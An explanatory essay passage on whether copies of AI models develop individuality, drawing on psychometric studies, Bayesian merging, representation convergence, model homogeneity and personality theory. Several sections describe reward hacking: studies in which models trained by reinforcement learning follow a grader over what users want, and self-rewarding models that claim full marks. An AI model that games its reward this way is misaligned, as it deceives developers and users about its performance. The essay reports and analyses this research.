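Several teams have given language models the questionnaires that psychologists give to people. Mainz University's *Chatbots with personality?*, a press release from November 2026, describes a study in *Scientific Reports* by Sophie Körner and colleagues. They questioned seven models ten times each, in German, and compared the answers with those of 70 people. The models' self-descriptions were fairly stable and scored higher than the people's on conscientiousness, agreeableness and emotional stability.

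That similarity between models is a problem for anyone looking for individuals. *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* gives the average Big Five scores of three OpenAI models over 20 runs each, on a scale from 1 to 5, next to figures for people. The last column applies the formula for repeatability to the three models:

| Trait | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | People (standard deviation) | Repeatability across the three models |
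|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 4.58 | 4.68 | 4.69 | 3.98 (0.66) | 0.05 |
| Conscientiousness | 4.06 | 4.12 | 4.69 | 3.55 (0.73) | 0.71 |
| Extraversion | 3.78 | 3.15 | 3.10 | 3.18 (0.90) | 0.65 |
| Agreeableness | 4.24 | 4.27 | 4.27 | 3.66 (0.72) | 0 |
| Neuroticism | 1.96 | 1.98 | 2.11 | 3.04 (0.88) | 0.03 |

The models differ from people far more than from one another in openness, agreeableness and neuroticism. Their answers all describe a person most employers would like to hire. The models differ from one another in conscientiousness and extraversion, but three models are too few for a firm estimate, and the comparison is uneven because GPT-5 is much more capable than GPT-3.5.

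The language of a personality test has some effect on chatbots' scores. Digital Trends' *New study finds chatbots exhibit different personality traits across languages* reports on research from the University of Science and Technology of China, published in *Royal Society Open Science*. Five chatbots answered a 60-statement Big Five questionnaire 30 times in English and 30 times in Mandarin, and one of them also answered it in French. Gemini 2.0 Flash was more conscientious and less prone to negative emotion in Mandarin. Open-mindedness scores barely changed for GPT-4o (4.74 in English and 4.81 in Mandarin) and DeepSeek-V3 (4.83 and 4.81). The researchers could not tell whether such differences came from the language itself, the training data or the way the models interpreted the translated statements.

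GPT-4o's answers to a different questionnaire shifted significantly across six languages, according to the Open University of Catalonia's page *A study has shown that ChatGPT displays different "personalities"*. When the researchers asked the model to answer as a native English speaker from Britain, Ireland or one of three other countries, its answers matched national stereotypes. One would expect this of a system that can enact many characters, since the request selects one.

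The answers would still be useful if they predicted what a model does. A team led by the University of Cambridge and Google DeepMind tried to make such tests more rigorous, using 18 models. Earlier researchers had often given a model the whole questionnaire at once, so each answer influenced the next. Gates Cambridge's *‘Personality test’ shows how AI chatbots mimic human traits* explains that the team instead used the same set of prompts with two questionnaires. They checked whether a model's extraversion score on one questionnaire correlated more closely with its extraversion score on the other than with its scores for other traits. This is a standard way to validate a test for people. But the two questionnaires would also agree if a model described the same character in both and then behaved differently.

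Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) criticised earlier work for relying mainly on simple self-reports and seldom checking them against behaviour. In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Psychology*, Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) compared the questionnaire scores of eight open models with each model's probability of generating text that expressed particular values or traits. They concluded that the questionnaires misrepresent the models' psychology.

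This fits with the classifier's success. People answer questionnaires by drawing on years of watching their own behaviour, however imperfectly, whereas an assistant's answers may come from training that directly rewarded it for sounding kind and dependable. Several assistants could then describe themselves in nearly the same way while writing, flattering and refusing quite differently, and a test that records only their self-descriptions would miss most of their individuality.

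### Copies that keep separate memories

A company can run thousands of copies of one model, all with identical weights that don't normally change as a copy is used. But programmers can give each copy a memory, usually notes about past conversations that a program adds to the copy's next prompt. Two copies with different notes receive different prompts, so they may behave differently.

An invented example shows how such differences can become permanent. A copy starts with two notes, one recording a blunt answer and one a gentle answer. Before each reply, it picks a note at random, answers in that manner and adds a note recording that answer. The first answer is blunt with probability 1/2. If it is, two of the three notes are blunt, and the second answer is blunt with probability 2/3. The probability of two blunt answers is therefore 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. Two gentle answers are equally likely, which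 leaves 1/3 for one of each. Likewise, after 100 answers, every number of blunt answers from 0 to 100 is equally likely.

The share of blunt answers changes less and less as notes accumulate, because one more hardly matters among hundreds. About a fifth of the copies end up blunt more than 80 per cent of the time, and another fifth less than 20 per cent, although all started out the same and neither manner is better. These lasting differences arise entirely because each answer makes similar answers more likely. If the copies picked only from their two original notes, all of them would stay blunt about half the time.

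Takata, Masumori and Ikegami (2024), in *Spontaneous Emergence of Agent Individuality through Social Interactions in LLM-Based Communities*, studied whether language model agents that talk to one another diverge. Programmers of earlier simulations had usually given each agent a fixed personality at the start, but Takata and colleagues gave their agents none. They worked from their Community First theory, based on studies of animals, that individuals form a group before they become different from one another. By the end of the simulation, their agents differed in behaviour, emotion and personality.

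The study appeared in the journal *Entropy* in December 2024. A later Live Science article, *AI can develop 'personality' spontaneously with minimal prompting, research shows*, cites it but names as project lead a graduate student, Masatoshi Fujiyama, who is not one of the paper's authors. The article also describes tests modelled on Maslow's hierarchy of needs, which ranks human needs from food and safety up to self-fulfilment. The article may have combined two projects, so the Maslow results may not come from the *Entropy* paper. Chetan Jaiswal, a computer scientist, told Live Science that what emerges is a "patterned profile" drawn from training data and is easy to modify.

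A language model normally picks its words partly at random, so two identical agents that talk to other agents soon write different things, get different replies and store different memories. Each may then settle into a character or keep changing with the conversation, depending on how strongly its memories lead it to act as it did before.

### Five agents and a feedback loop

*Self-Emergence Agent Architecture* (Liu, 2026) makes that pull explicit in a simulation of five agents that start out identical. At each step, an agent is in one of four states (calm, alert, impulsive or pessimistic), each with fixed levels of cooperation, risk-taking and expressiveness. The simulation doesn't use a language model at this stage.

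Each agent has a set of "experience needs", which begin the same for all five but then change in small random steps, separately for each agent. When an agent's state suits its current needs, the program raises its preference V for that state, by at most 0.05 at a time, and when the state suits them badly the program lowers V. The chance of entering a state is proportional to

(its original chance) × e^(4V)

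A preference of 0.5 multiplies a state's weight by e², or about 7.4, and a preference of 1 multiplies it by about 55. An agent enters a favoured state more often, so the program has more chances to strengthen the preference if the state is still suitable.

Liu ran the simulation 30 times for 600 steps. Agents typically settled into one dominant state, and the five agents in a run ended with an average of about 2.8 different dominant states among them. In one run, an agent changed its dominant state twice and settled only at step 508. In control runs, the program calculated the same signals but never used them to change an agent's preferences, and no agent settled into a dominant state.

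Most of this result follows from the design. The random needs push the agents apart, and the feedback turns a passing difference into a lasting one, much as the filing rule did for the copies with notes. In the control runs, the rules that govern an agent's states cannot change, so they were certain to remain identical. Liu also varied the size of the update. The agents did not diverge when it was zero, and they diverged more as it grew, up to a limit. This confirms that the feedback causes the divergence in his program, but not that agents built without the feedback would develop it.

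Being in a group did not contribute to the divergence either, although the theory behind the program gives the group an important role. Each agent keeps a running average of what the group does, but this average never affects the agent's preferences. If five agents each picked one of the four states independently and at random, they would end up with 3.05 different states on average, slightly more than Liu's agents did.

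The settled states lasted only while the simulated world supported them. In another experiment, Liu waited 300 steps and then reversed the signal for each agent's dominant state, so that being in that state weakened the agent's preference for it. All 150 agents, from 30 runs, moved to a different dominant state, half of them within 152 steps. They then became almost as settled as before.

In the last step, Liu gave DeepSeek-Chat, a commercial language model, a profile of each agent and asked it to speak in the first person. In an "interview", an impulsive agent accurately described itself as far more inclined to take risks than the group. In one run of a discussion about sending an expedition for supplies, all five agents named the impulsive one as the member they agreed with least. Because Liu supplied the profiles, these results show that the model can play five different characters on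 request, as Marks and colleagues would expect, but they don't show that five copies of it had diverged.

Other designs explicitly reward agents for being different. A 2021 method for training teams of agents, called the Emergence of Individuality, trains a classifier to recognise each agent from what that agent observes, and gives the agent a bonus when the classifier is right. This can help a team divide up its work, but it can't show whether the agents would become different without the bonus.

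A fairer test would start with copies of one model, give them ordinary memories and reward them only for solving problems. After some months, the researchers would check whether the copies were still equally good at solving problems and whether their habits extended to unfamiliar tasks. They could then swap the copies' memories, which is impossible with mice. If copy A took on copy B's habits as soon as it received B's memories, the habits would come from the memories, and the problem-solving weights would be the same in both copies.

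## When individual differences shrink or disappear

Copies of a language model can become different if they keep separate memories. Conversely, learners that start with very different assumptions come to make almost the same predictions after enough shared experience. If this happened to every capable learner, intelligence could exist without individuality.

### Two learners and one coin

Suppose Carla and Dev watch someone toss a coin. Carla expects it to land heads one time in ten, and Dev expects nine times in ten. Each has a prior of a standard form, the Beta distribution: Beta(1, 9) for Carla and Beta(9, 1) for Dev. A learner with the prior Beta(a, b) behaves as if it had already seen a heads and b tails. After n tosses with h heads, it gives the next head a probability of

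(a + h) / (a + b + n)

After 600 heads in 1,000 tosses, Carla's probability is 601/1,010, or 0.595, and Dev's is 609/1,010, or 0.603. The gap between them after n tosses is 8 / (10 + n), however the coin lands. It falls from 0.8 at the start to 0.4 after 10 tosses, 0.07 after 100 and 0.008 after 1,000.

In 1962, the mathematicians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved that this is true of much more than coins. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* explains their theorem. Let P and Q be the probabilities that two learners give to everything that could happen in an endless stream of observations. Suppose that any event P considers to have zero probability also has zero probability under Q. If both learners see the same data and update their probabilities correctly, then

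max |P(A | data so far) − Q(A | data so far)| → 0

where A can be any event in the rest of the stream, however distant. So the largest disagreement the learners have about the future shrinks to nothing. The learner with probabilities Q is certain in advance that this will happen, and if the condition also holds in the other direction, both learners are. Parmigiani (2012), in *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory*, puts the condition informally: the learners must be rational and "not too opinionated".

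The theorem doesn't require either learner to have any particular bias, such as a preference for simple rules. Many differences that come from starting assumptions could therefore be temporary.

### Where the theorem stops

Someone who is certain that the coin lands heads exactly one time in ten will still think so after 600 heads in 1,000 tosses. The theorem doesn't apply to that person, who has ruled out every other rate. Learners who rule nothing out can also disagree for a long time. With the priors Beta(100, 900) and Beta(900, 100), two learners would start with the same expectations as Carla and Dev, 0.1 and 0.9, but after the same 1,000 tosses they would expect 0.35 and 0.75. They will eventually agree, but the theorem doesn't give the number of tosses needed.

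A small amount of shared data can even increase disagreement. Suppose two people both think that rain tomorrow is 50 per cent likely. One is 90 per cent sure that a certain forecaster tells the truth, and the other is 90 per cent sure that the forecaster always says the opposite. When the forecaster predicts rain, the first person's probability of rain rises to 90 per cent and the second's falls to 10 per cent. Their estimates would converge once they had checked enough forecasts against the weather.

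The requirement of shared data fails whenever learners choose what to observe. Greedy learners that have settled on different levers see different payoffs, so the theorem doesn't apply to them, even if their priors are identical. The theorem also doesn't help an AIXI with a dogmatic prior. The prior isn't too opinionated for the theorem, since it gives some probability to every environment the ordinary prior allows, but the agent avoids the one action that would refute its belief. If it could watch another agent try that action in the same environment, one observation would be enough to refute the belief.

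Merging also applies only to what the learners later observe, so Ana and Ben could still believe opposite rules about berries that don't grow in their wood.

Finally, people who agree about the facts may act differently. Suppose a ticket costs 60 cents and pays a dollar if the next toss is heads. After 1,000 tosses, Dev buys it and Carla does not, because he puts the probability of heads above 0.6 and she puts it below. If the true probability is 0.6, both do equally well on average. More shared tosses would narrow the range of prices at which they disagree. But if Carla disliked gambling, no number of tosses would change that, because the theorem is about beliefs, not preferences.

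### Averaging many networks

Engineers can reduce individual differences more directly by training many networks for one task and combining their answers. Suppose the networks differ only in their random seed, and 60 per cent of them classify one picture correctly while 40 per cent classify another correctly. On each picture, two networks picked at random have only a 52 per cent chance of both being right or both being wrong.

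Suppose 101 networks vote, and the vote counts as correct if more than half choose the right answer. This committee gets the first picture right about 98 per cent of the time and the second about 2 per cent. Two separately trained committees would match on either picture about 96 per cent of the time. Voting removes most of the difference between individuals, but it also makes a common mistake nearly certain. A committee of the BERT copies would likewise fail on passive sentences, because every copy did.

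Averaging can also create a disposition that no member has. The right-associating and left-associating mice in the earlier example chose right on 20 and 80 per cent of blank trials, so their average is 50 per cent, the balanced strategy. The average isn't always an improvement. If one robot passes a tree on the left and another passes it on the right, a robot that follows the average of their paths will hit the tree.

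Committees can still differ if their members have different designs or training data. *Neural Thickets* (2026) describes a method that uses less compute. It makes random changes to the weights of a single pretrained model, checks which changes help with a task, and combines the predictions of several variants. Any habit the variants all inherit from that model would probably remain in their combined predictions.

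### Identical copies and erased memories

Copies of a trained system don't differ from one another, but they keep all of its dispositions. If a model guesses too readily, so does every copy. Whether copying removes individuality depends on whether a thousand copies count as a thousand indistinguishable individuals or as one individual in a thousand conversations.

Companies have economic reasons to use copies of one model. *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, an essay on AI training, points out that training is a one-time cost spread over billions of user sessions. Updating the weights separately for each user would give up some of this advantage and allow the copies to diverge.

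Erasing a copy's memory after each task returns it to its state at the end of training. This removes any habits the copy picked up from earlier tasks, and the differences between copies that those habits caused, but it doesn't remove habits from training. The copy is still intelligent in the sense used here, because it applies what it learned in training to new problems and can learn within a task.

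A model whose memory is erased after each session can't learn from one task to the next. The essay describes AI companies betting that this may not matter much. New employees often need about six months to become useful, but if a model could keep six months of work in its context during a single session, it might learn a job without any change to its weights. In a session that long, a copy would also have time to develop its own habits before its memory was erased.

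Programmers could pool the copies' memories instead of erasing them. If every copy received the same notes from all the others, they would have the shared data that the merging theorem requires and could keep learning without becoming different from one another. They could still all get stuck on a poor option, as customers can when they all read the same reviews.

### Do different networks see the same world?

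Separately built systems may also become alike without anyone intending it. A neural network represents a picture or sentence as a list of numbers. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis. As *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) summarises it, these representations become more alike as models grow larger and more capable, even if the models have different designs and tasks and some learn from pictures and others from text. The proposed reason is that the representations all approximate the structure of the same world.

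Researchers compare which items each network treats as similar. They can't compare the networks' internal numbers directly, because two networks may use them differently. One measure finds the ten nearest neighbours of each picture in both networks and counts how many appear on both lists. With about 1,000 pictures, chance would give an average of 0.1 shared neighbours per picture, so an average of 3 would show a strong resemblance. Other measures, including centred kernel alignment, compare all the similarities at once.

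*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger et al., 2026) identified two ways in which such scores can be too high. If a representation contains far more numbers than there are pictures, even random numbers place all the pictures about equally far apart, so two random networks can look alike. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 30-layer networks allow 900 comparisons, and the best of 900 chance scores may be quite high.

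Gröger and colleagues corrected for this by shuffling the items to see what scores chance would produce. After the correction, the global measures mostly stopped rising with model size, but the agreement about neighbours kept rising. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) notes that even this agreement is limited, because the models agreed on which items were neighbours but not on the distances between them. Gröger and colleagues called their weaker claim the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

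*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) used dozens of pretrained models and thousands of runs of simpler ones to show that the correction itself could have removed the global trend, because of how it treats the best score over many layers. Global convergence therefore remains an open question. The same paper finds that the training procedure and objective determine in which respects separately trained models reliably agree. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) makes the more basic objection that accidental correlations become more numerous as models grow, so similar scores may not reflect any shared knowledge of the world.

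The best-supported finding is that models agree more about which things are alike as they get larger. This would make their knowledge less individual, but not necessarily their behaviour. Ana and Ben could agree completely about which berries are alike even if only one of them eats the green ones.

### The "Artificial Hivemind"

Showing that models behave similarly requires separate evidence. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested more than 70 language models on 100 real user requests that have no single right answer, such as writing a motto or a product description. Each model answered each request 50 times. Another program turned each answer into a list of numbers and scored each pair of answers for similarity, with a maximum score of 1.

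In 79 per cent of model-request pairs, the model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models produced exactly the same motto, and GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, which come from different companies, shared whole phrases in their descriptions of an iPhone case. When 25 models wrote metaphors about time, most of the answers called time a river. Jiang and colleagues could not identify the cause, but suggested that developers may use similar data or train on text from one another's models. They also warned that combining such models may not produce varied answers.

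Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argued that these scores look more dramatic than they are. The original comparison used pairs of answers to unrelated questions, which have a typical similarity of about 0.11. Any two sensible answers to the same question will score much higher, because they share a topic and a format. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore measured pairs of answers to the same question that express different ideas, identifying these pairs in two ways:

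| Pairs of answers to the same question | Similarity above 0.7 (%) | Similarity above 0.8 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs, in the original study | 81 | 61 |
| Different ideas, as labelled by a language model | 54 | 20 |
| Different ideas, as grouped by a clustering program | 61 | 32 |

The first row comes from a test with settings meant to make the answers more varied. Pairs in the original study passed the 0.8 mark two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas, so the effect is real but smaller than the original comparison implied.

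The critics also found that time was one of the least varied of twelve topics. Yet in their own data, a river appeared in 80.5 per cent of 750 metaphors for time from 15 newer models, and in 90.2 per cent of 2,150 answers from the original study. People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so the models may be no more uniform than human writers, but nobody has a good human comparison yet. Schaeffer and colleagues began to collect one, but suspected that most of the submissions came from language models.

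The habit is also easy to weaken. When the prompt told the models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, or to avoid the metaphor that most models would choose, the share of the most common idea across the twelve topics fell from 48 per cent to about 35, counting only answers that expressed a clear idea. Fewer answers did so under these prompts. The models therefore use the river metaphor by default but can write others.

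Another of the original measurements shows how much the models still differ. Jiang and colleagues found that the 50 most similar answers to a question came from about 8 of the 25 models on average. If every model wrote entirely in its own way, all 50 would come from one model. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that about 22 models would appear if the models were interchangeable. Eight is much closer to the result for separate styles than to the result for interchangeable models, which is consistent with classifiers' success at telling models apart by their writing.

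Chetan Rane of Scale AI, which supplies training data, said that models had become less alike over the previous year because some developers concentrated on coding and others on business or consumer uses (Kantrowitz, 2026, *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*). This is one supplier's impression, and it mostly concerns differences in ability.

### How varied training can spread one disposition

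The training Rane described is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. A trait can spread this way even if nobody rewards it directly. Suppose a model begins 20 of every 100 answers by working out how someone will mark them. Those answers succeed 70 per cent of the time, and the others 50 per cent. If each kind of answer becomes more common in proportion to its success, the trait's share rises from 20 per cent to 14 / (14 + 40), or about 26 per cent.

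The Price equation, which biologists use to study natural selection, gives the same result:

change in the trait's share = Cov(trait, reward) / average reward

The covariance, Cov, measures how much the trait and the reward vary together. In the example it is 0.032 and the average reward is 0.54, so the share rises by 0.06. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested the equation on a small simulated learner whose reward depended only on the quality of its actions. A trait that was only correlated with quality rose and fell almost exactly as the equation predicted. But a trait that no action had at the start could not spread, however strongly it would have been linked to reward. The merging theorem has a similar limit, because no data can raise a probability that a learner has set to zero. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* makes the related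 point that training can only reward the motivations a model happens to try.

The variety of the training affects which traits spread. Suppose a developer trains a model on 10,000 practice problems, divided equally among environments that each have their own kind of task. The model needs 100 problems from one environment to learn a trick that works only there, and 5,000 problems of any kind to learn a strategy that works everywhere. With 10 environments, it learns all ten tricks within the first 1,000 problems, long before it learns the general strategy. With 1,000 environments, each supplies only 10 problems, so the model never learns any of the tricks but still learns the general strategy halfway through training.

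Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Teun van der Weij et al., 2026) presents a mathematical framework for such effects, called Trait Selection Decomposition. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments. One such strategy is reward-seeking, working out what will earn a high score and doing that.

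*Physics of RL*, an essay with a simpler model, reaches a similar conclusion. Even if reward-seeking is very unlikely at first, enough variety makes it dominant. Each tenfold drop in its starting probability requires multiplying the variety by roughly the same factor. A reader's comment on the essay adds that practice in one environment has to strengthen the general strategy in the others faster than the model can learn each local skill.

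Such training could give a model a very broad disposition that is not idiosyncratic. Suppose five companies each train a model in thousands of environments. They use different environments, random seeds and designs, but high scores earn reward in every environment. If all five models become reward-seekers, the trait will appear in unfamiliar tasks and last as long as the weights stay the same. But it would not distinguish one model from another, just as an interest in food does not distinguish one laboratory rat from another. Varied training would have left out the small tricks that might have distinguished the models.

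There is good evidence that reinforcement learning can produce broad dispositions. *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) describes training an OpenAI model partly on realistic scenarios that rewarded traits such as truthfulness and fairness. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models* reports that the model improved on 44 of 53 tests, although the scenarios made up only a small share of the training. Training on health scenarios alone also improved results on tests of deception. This research took place within one company, so it doesn't show that separately built models would acquire the same traits.

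The evidence on reward-seeking across companies is mixed. In July 2026, Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of reinforcement learning and taught each one that its grader rewarded one thing while its users or developers wanted another. Later versions were more likely to follow the grader. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat this with Olmo 3, an open model, and did not find the effect. Olmo's training may have been shorter or less varied, or reward-seeking may depend on details that differ between developers.

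Even identical training pressure may not produce identical motives. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward-seeking is only one of several motives that would do equally well in training. One model might aim for a high score and another for the approval of whoever reads the score. As long as high scores bring approval, the two behave alike and training doesn't favor either. In Redwood Research's account, the outcome of training also depends on what a model was likely to become beforehand, which it compares to a Bayesian prior. So two models could share a broad strategy and still behave differently when a high score doesn't bring approval.

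Convergence also depends on an outside standard. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (2026), Zhong trained a small Qwen model 60 times, each time from the same starting model and with the same 2,400 prompts in the same order. After each answer, the model gave itself a score from 0 to 9, which was used as the reward. The resulting models differed widely. Some claimed human feelings, one kind expressed love for the universe, and others produced strings of hyphenated nonsense or announced that their answer deserved full marks. Zhong calls it a toy project, and the versions that wrote nonsense were clearly less able than the rest. Still, sharing the same prompts did not keep the models alike when each one scored its own answers.

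## Whether learned heuristics amount to a personality

Some of Zhong's models habitually wrote that their answers deserved full marks. Whether such a habit is part of a personality depends on what a trait is, which psychologists and philosophers still dispute.

Some of the copies of BERT relied on a single cue, word overlap, and largely ignored grammar. This heuristic was lasting and idiosyncratic, but few people would call a way of judging sentences a character trait.

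### Regularities, causes and motives

On the simplest account, a trait is a regularity in behaviour. The psychologists David Buss and Kenneth Craik developed this idea in the early 1980s by counting acts. In their view, calling Tom stingy means that, over some period, he has done more stingy things than most people. The description helps predict what Tom will do next, but it doesn't explain why he does it.

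Other psychologists treat a trait as a cause of the regularity. Gordon Allport, an early defender of traits, held that they are as real as height or eye colour, according to *Traits and Types* (Dewey, 2007). *Trait explanations in personality psychology* (McCrae and Costa, 1995) describes traits as basic dispositions that combine with outside influences to produce a person's habits, attitudes and skills. By this account, relying on word overlap would not be a trait, though a trait might help produce it. For example, a careless person might come to rely on matching words because checking the grammar is tedious.

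Critics reply that such explanations are often circular. If the only evidence that Tom is stingy is that he never buys a round of drinks, his stinginess can't explain why he never buys one. The explanation needs separate evidence of the cause.

*What is an animal personality?* (Kaiser and Müller, 2021) also treats traits as dispositions, and compares them to the fragility of a glass, which shows only when something strikes it. Researchers can't observe boldness itself, only what animals do when there is a risk. Kaiser and Müller examined thirty studies of boldness and found that surprisingly many gave no reason for treating the measured behaviour as a sign of it. They suggest defining boldness as a tendency to take risks under a real or possible threat, and accepting only tests that involve such a threat, so that exploring a place the animal knows to be safe counts as activity rather than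 boldness.

Anyone who calls BERT's reliance on word overlap a sign of a trait has to say which trait. If it is a general tendency to use the easiest cue that works, the same copy of BERT should take shortcuts in other tasks too. If it is only a tendency to match words, the trait is no broader than the habit.

A third group of writers hold that a personality also requires motives, feelings or a view of oneself. *Two Senses of “Why”*, a philosophical essay on how people explain actions, describes someone who gives their supervisor a birthday card. The giver may be kind or merely obsequious, depending on their reasons. Mischel and Shoda (1995), in *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality*, list feelings, goals, ways of thinking about oneself, expectations and plans among the parts of a personality.

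These accounts give different verdicts on a fish, a trained network and a language model's persona:

| A trait is | Molly that swims faster than its sisters | BERT copy that relies on word overlap | Persona that flatters users |
|---|---|---|---|
| a regularity in behaviour | Yes, the difference lasts for weeks | Yes, but a very narrow one | Yes, if it persists across conversations |
| a cause of the regularity | Probably, but nobody has identified the cause | The habit has a cause, which may produce nothing else | Probably, since researchers can strengthen flattery inside a network |
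| something that also involves motives, feelings or a view of oneself | Too little evidence | No sign of any | Disputed |

Adolphs and Xu leave fish in a grey zone where more research is needed. With networks, unlike fish, researchers can look for a cause without inferring it from the behaviour. Researchers traced the difference in strategy between the BERT copies to the last few layers. This answers the objection of circularity, but a cause that produces a single habit is hardly what McCrae and Costa mean by a basic disposition.

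### The person–situation dispute

All three accounts assume there are regularities to explain. In his 1968 book *Personality and Assessment*, the psychologist Walter Mischel questioned how broad these regularities are, even in people. The evidence did not support psychologists' expectation that a conscientious person would be more conscientious than others in almost every situation.

*Toward an Integrative Science of the Person* (Mischel, 2004) describes a 1929 study in which Theodore Newcomb observed 51 boys in 21 situations at a summer camp, recording such things as how much each boy talked at table and how often he played alone. The average correlation between situations was only about 0.14. Other researchers got similar results over the next fifty years. Many psychologists read Mischel's earlier book as an attack on the idea of personality, but he writes that he meant they had been looking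 for consistency in the wrong places.

One response was to average each person's behaviour over many occasions. Fleeson, in *Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate*, describes studies in which people rated their current behaviour several times a day for a few weeks. A typical person's behaviour varied more between occasions than average behaviour varied between people. Someone might be talkative at a party and silent in a seminar an hour later. Yet people's averages in one week correlated at about 0.9 with their averages in another.

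These findings are compatible because small consistencies add up. If single occasions have a correlation of r, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the correlation between two averages of n occasions each:

R = nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Suppose r is only 0.2 and each person makes five ratings a day. A weekly average then covers 35 occasions, and the correlation between two weekly averages is 7 / 7.8, or 0.90. Even Newcomb's 0.14 would give 0.77 for averages of 21 situations each, if the two sets were of the same kind. Combining many observations also helps classifiers recognise a language model by its writing.

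Fleeson and Gallagher (2009) combined fifteen such studies in *The Implications of Big-Five Standing for the Distribution of Trait Manifestation*. According to *How Stable, Really?*, each person's behaviour again varied more than people differed from one another, but scores on ordinary personality questionnaires predicted people's average behaviour. However, people rated themselves, so some of the agreement may come from a fixed idea of what they are like.

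Fleeson concludes that both sides were right. Traits predict what a person does on average much better than what the person will do at a given moment. It would be unfair to require more consistency of a machine. A model's caution in one conversation may be only weakly related to its caution in the next, as with people. A tester would then need dozens of conversations to find out whether one model is more cautious than another.

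### Stable if–then patterns

Mischel and Shoda thought averaging discarded the most interesting part of the evidence. They compared relying on averages to knowing that San Francisco is cooler than Los Angeles without understanding what makes the weather change. In Mischel's example, two people are equally aggressive on average. One bullies people with less power and is friendly to those with more, while the other does the reverse. If each keeps to the same pattern for years, they differ greatly in character despite their equal averages.

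To see whether such patterns are real, Mischel and Shoda used observations of children aged 7 to 13 at another summer camp. Observers watched each child for an average of 167 hours over six weeks and recorded how the child behaved in five situations: when another child teased or threatened them, when another child approached in a friendly way, and when an adult praised them, warned them, or punished them with time out.

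The researchers scored each child relative to how the others behaved in the same situation, which removed the effect of situations that make most children angry. They then compared each child's pattern of scores on one set of occasions with the pattern on a separate set. If children differed only in their general level of aggression, the remaining variation would be noise, and the average correlation between the two patterns would be zero. It was 0.47 for verbal aggression, 0.41 for compliance, 0.28 for whining and 0.19 for friendly or helpful talk.

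Child 9 was far more verbally aggressive than others after a warning from an adult, but less aggressive than others when another child was friendly. Child 28 was most aggressive when another child was friendly. For verbal aggression, the patterns were just as stable when the researchers compared only the three unpleasant situations. But correlations below 0.5 leave a lot of variation unexplained, and the camp treated children with behaviour problems, so other children might have less distinctive patterns.

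Another study links these patterns to how people see themselves. It followed 63 college students through a semester, observing how conscientious they were in places such as the classroom, dormitory and library. Students who saw themselves as consistent were no more consistent across different kinds of situation than the others. But their if–then patterns had a stability of nearly 0.5, while the other students' patterns had almost none. People who call themselves consistent may mean that they react to a given situation in the same way each time.

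### From a heuristic to a pattern

If personality is defined by if–then patterns, a set of heuristics can more easily count as one, because a heuristic is already an if–then rule. BERT's rule, for example, is that if all the words of the second sentence appear in the first, the second follows from the first. A set of such rules would not count as personality under a theory that requires the same behaviour in every situation, because each rule applies only under its own conditions.

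Mischel argues that adapting well depends on making fine distinctions between situations, and that responding to all of them in the same broad way is a handicap. On this view, a very capable solver that adjusts its speed and caution to each problem may still have a personality, even if it has no fixed settings, since its pattern of adjustment can differ from another solver's.

Suppose one solver checks 90 per cent of its answers just after a mistake, 70 per cent on an unfamiliar topic and 20 per cent when somebody is waiting. Another checks 50, 70 and 60 per cent in the same situations. Both average 60 per cent, so they are equally careful only on average. If the figures are the same a month later, the first solver consistently reacts strongly to mistakes and to somebody waiting, and the second hardly does. Most people would call the first one nervous if it were a person.

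But stability alone is too weak a requirement. The mistakes of Jordan's picture-sorting networks were perfectly stable, but useless for predicting how a network would do on a new picture. Mischel and Shoda avoid this problem by defining situations in terms of their psychological features instead of place or activity. A person sensitive to rejection should react to a partner's criticism both in the kitchen and on holiday, and also to a partner's inattention.

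A pattern therefore has to predict behaviour in new situations of the same type. The BERT copies do this for misleading sentences, including kinds that were not in their training, but misleading sentences are a narrow type of situation. A set of heuristics would come closer to a personality if its rules covered broader types and if a single disposition explained several of them, as sensitivity to rejection does. In Mischel and Shoda's theory, a person's if–then patterns come from beliefs, feelings, goals and plans that activate one another. Even a long list of rules lacks this organisation if a program learned each rule separately.

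### Character in machines

A 2018 essay drew a parallel between animal personality and the effort to build artificial general intelligence. It argued that such a system could have a "personality" too, and that discussions of its effects had neglected this possibility. The analogy is a reason to look for individual differences in machines, but not evidence that they exist. Research on insects is an encouraging precedent. Kaiser and Müller note that scientists long doubted or even ridiculed the idea that insects have personalities, until studies began to find lasting differences between individuals.

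*The importance of AI character* (MacAskill and Davidson, 2026), from the research organisation Forethought, defines character as a set of stable behavioural dispositions that shapes, among other things, how an agent deals with ethically significant situations. Such situations involve choice, ambiguity or conflicting considerations. An AI doesn't have to resemble a person to have a character in this sense, so an AI that rigidly follows fixed rules has one too. Character can also belong to a whole system rather than the network alone, so it may depend on the system prompt (standing instructions from the developer), on filters that block some outputs, or on several AIs that work together as one.

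In one example, an AI that manages a company's logistics notices that somebody is ordering DNA samples and laboratory equipment from several suppliers to a single address. An AI with one character does nothing because it only does its job, while an AI with another contacts the authorities. Both can notice the pattern, so they differ in character rather than ability.

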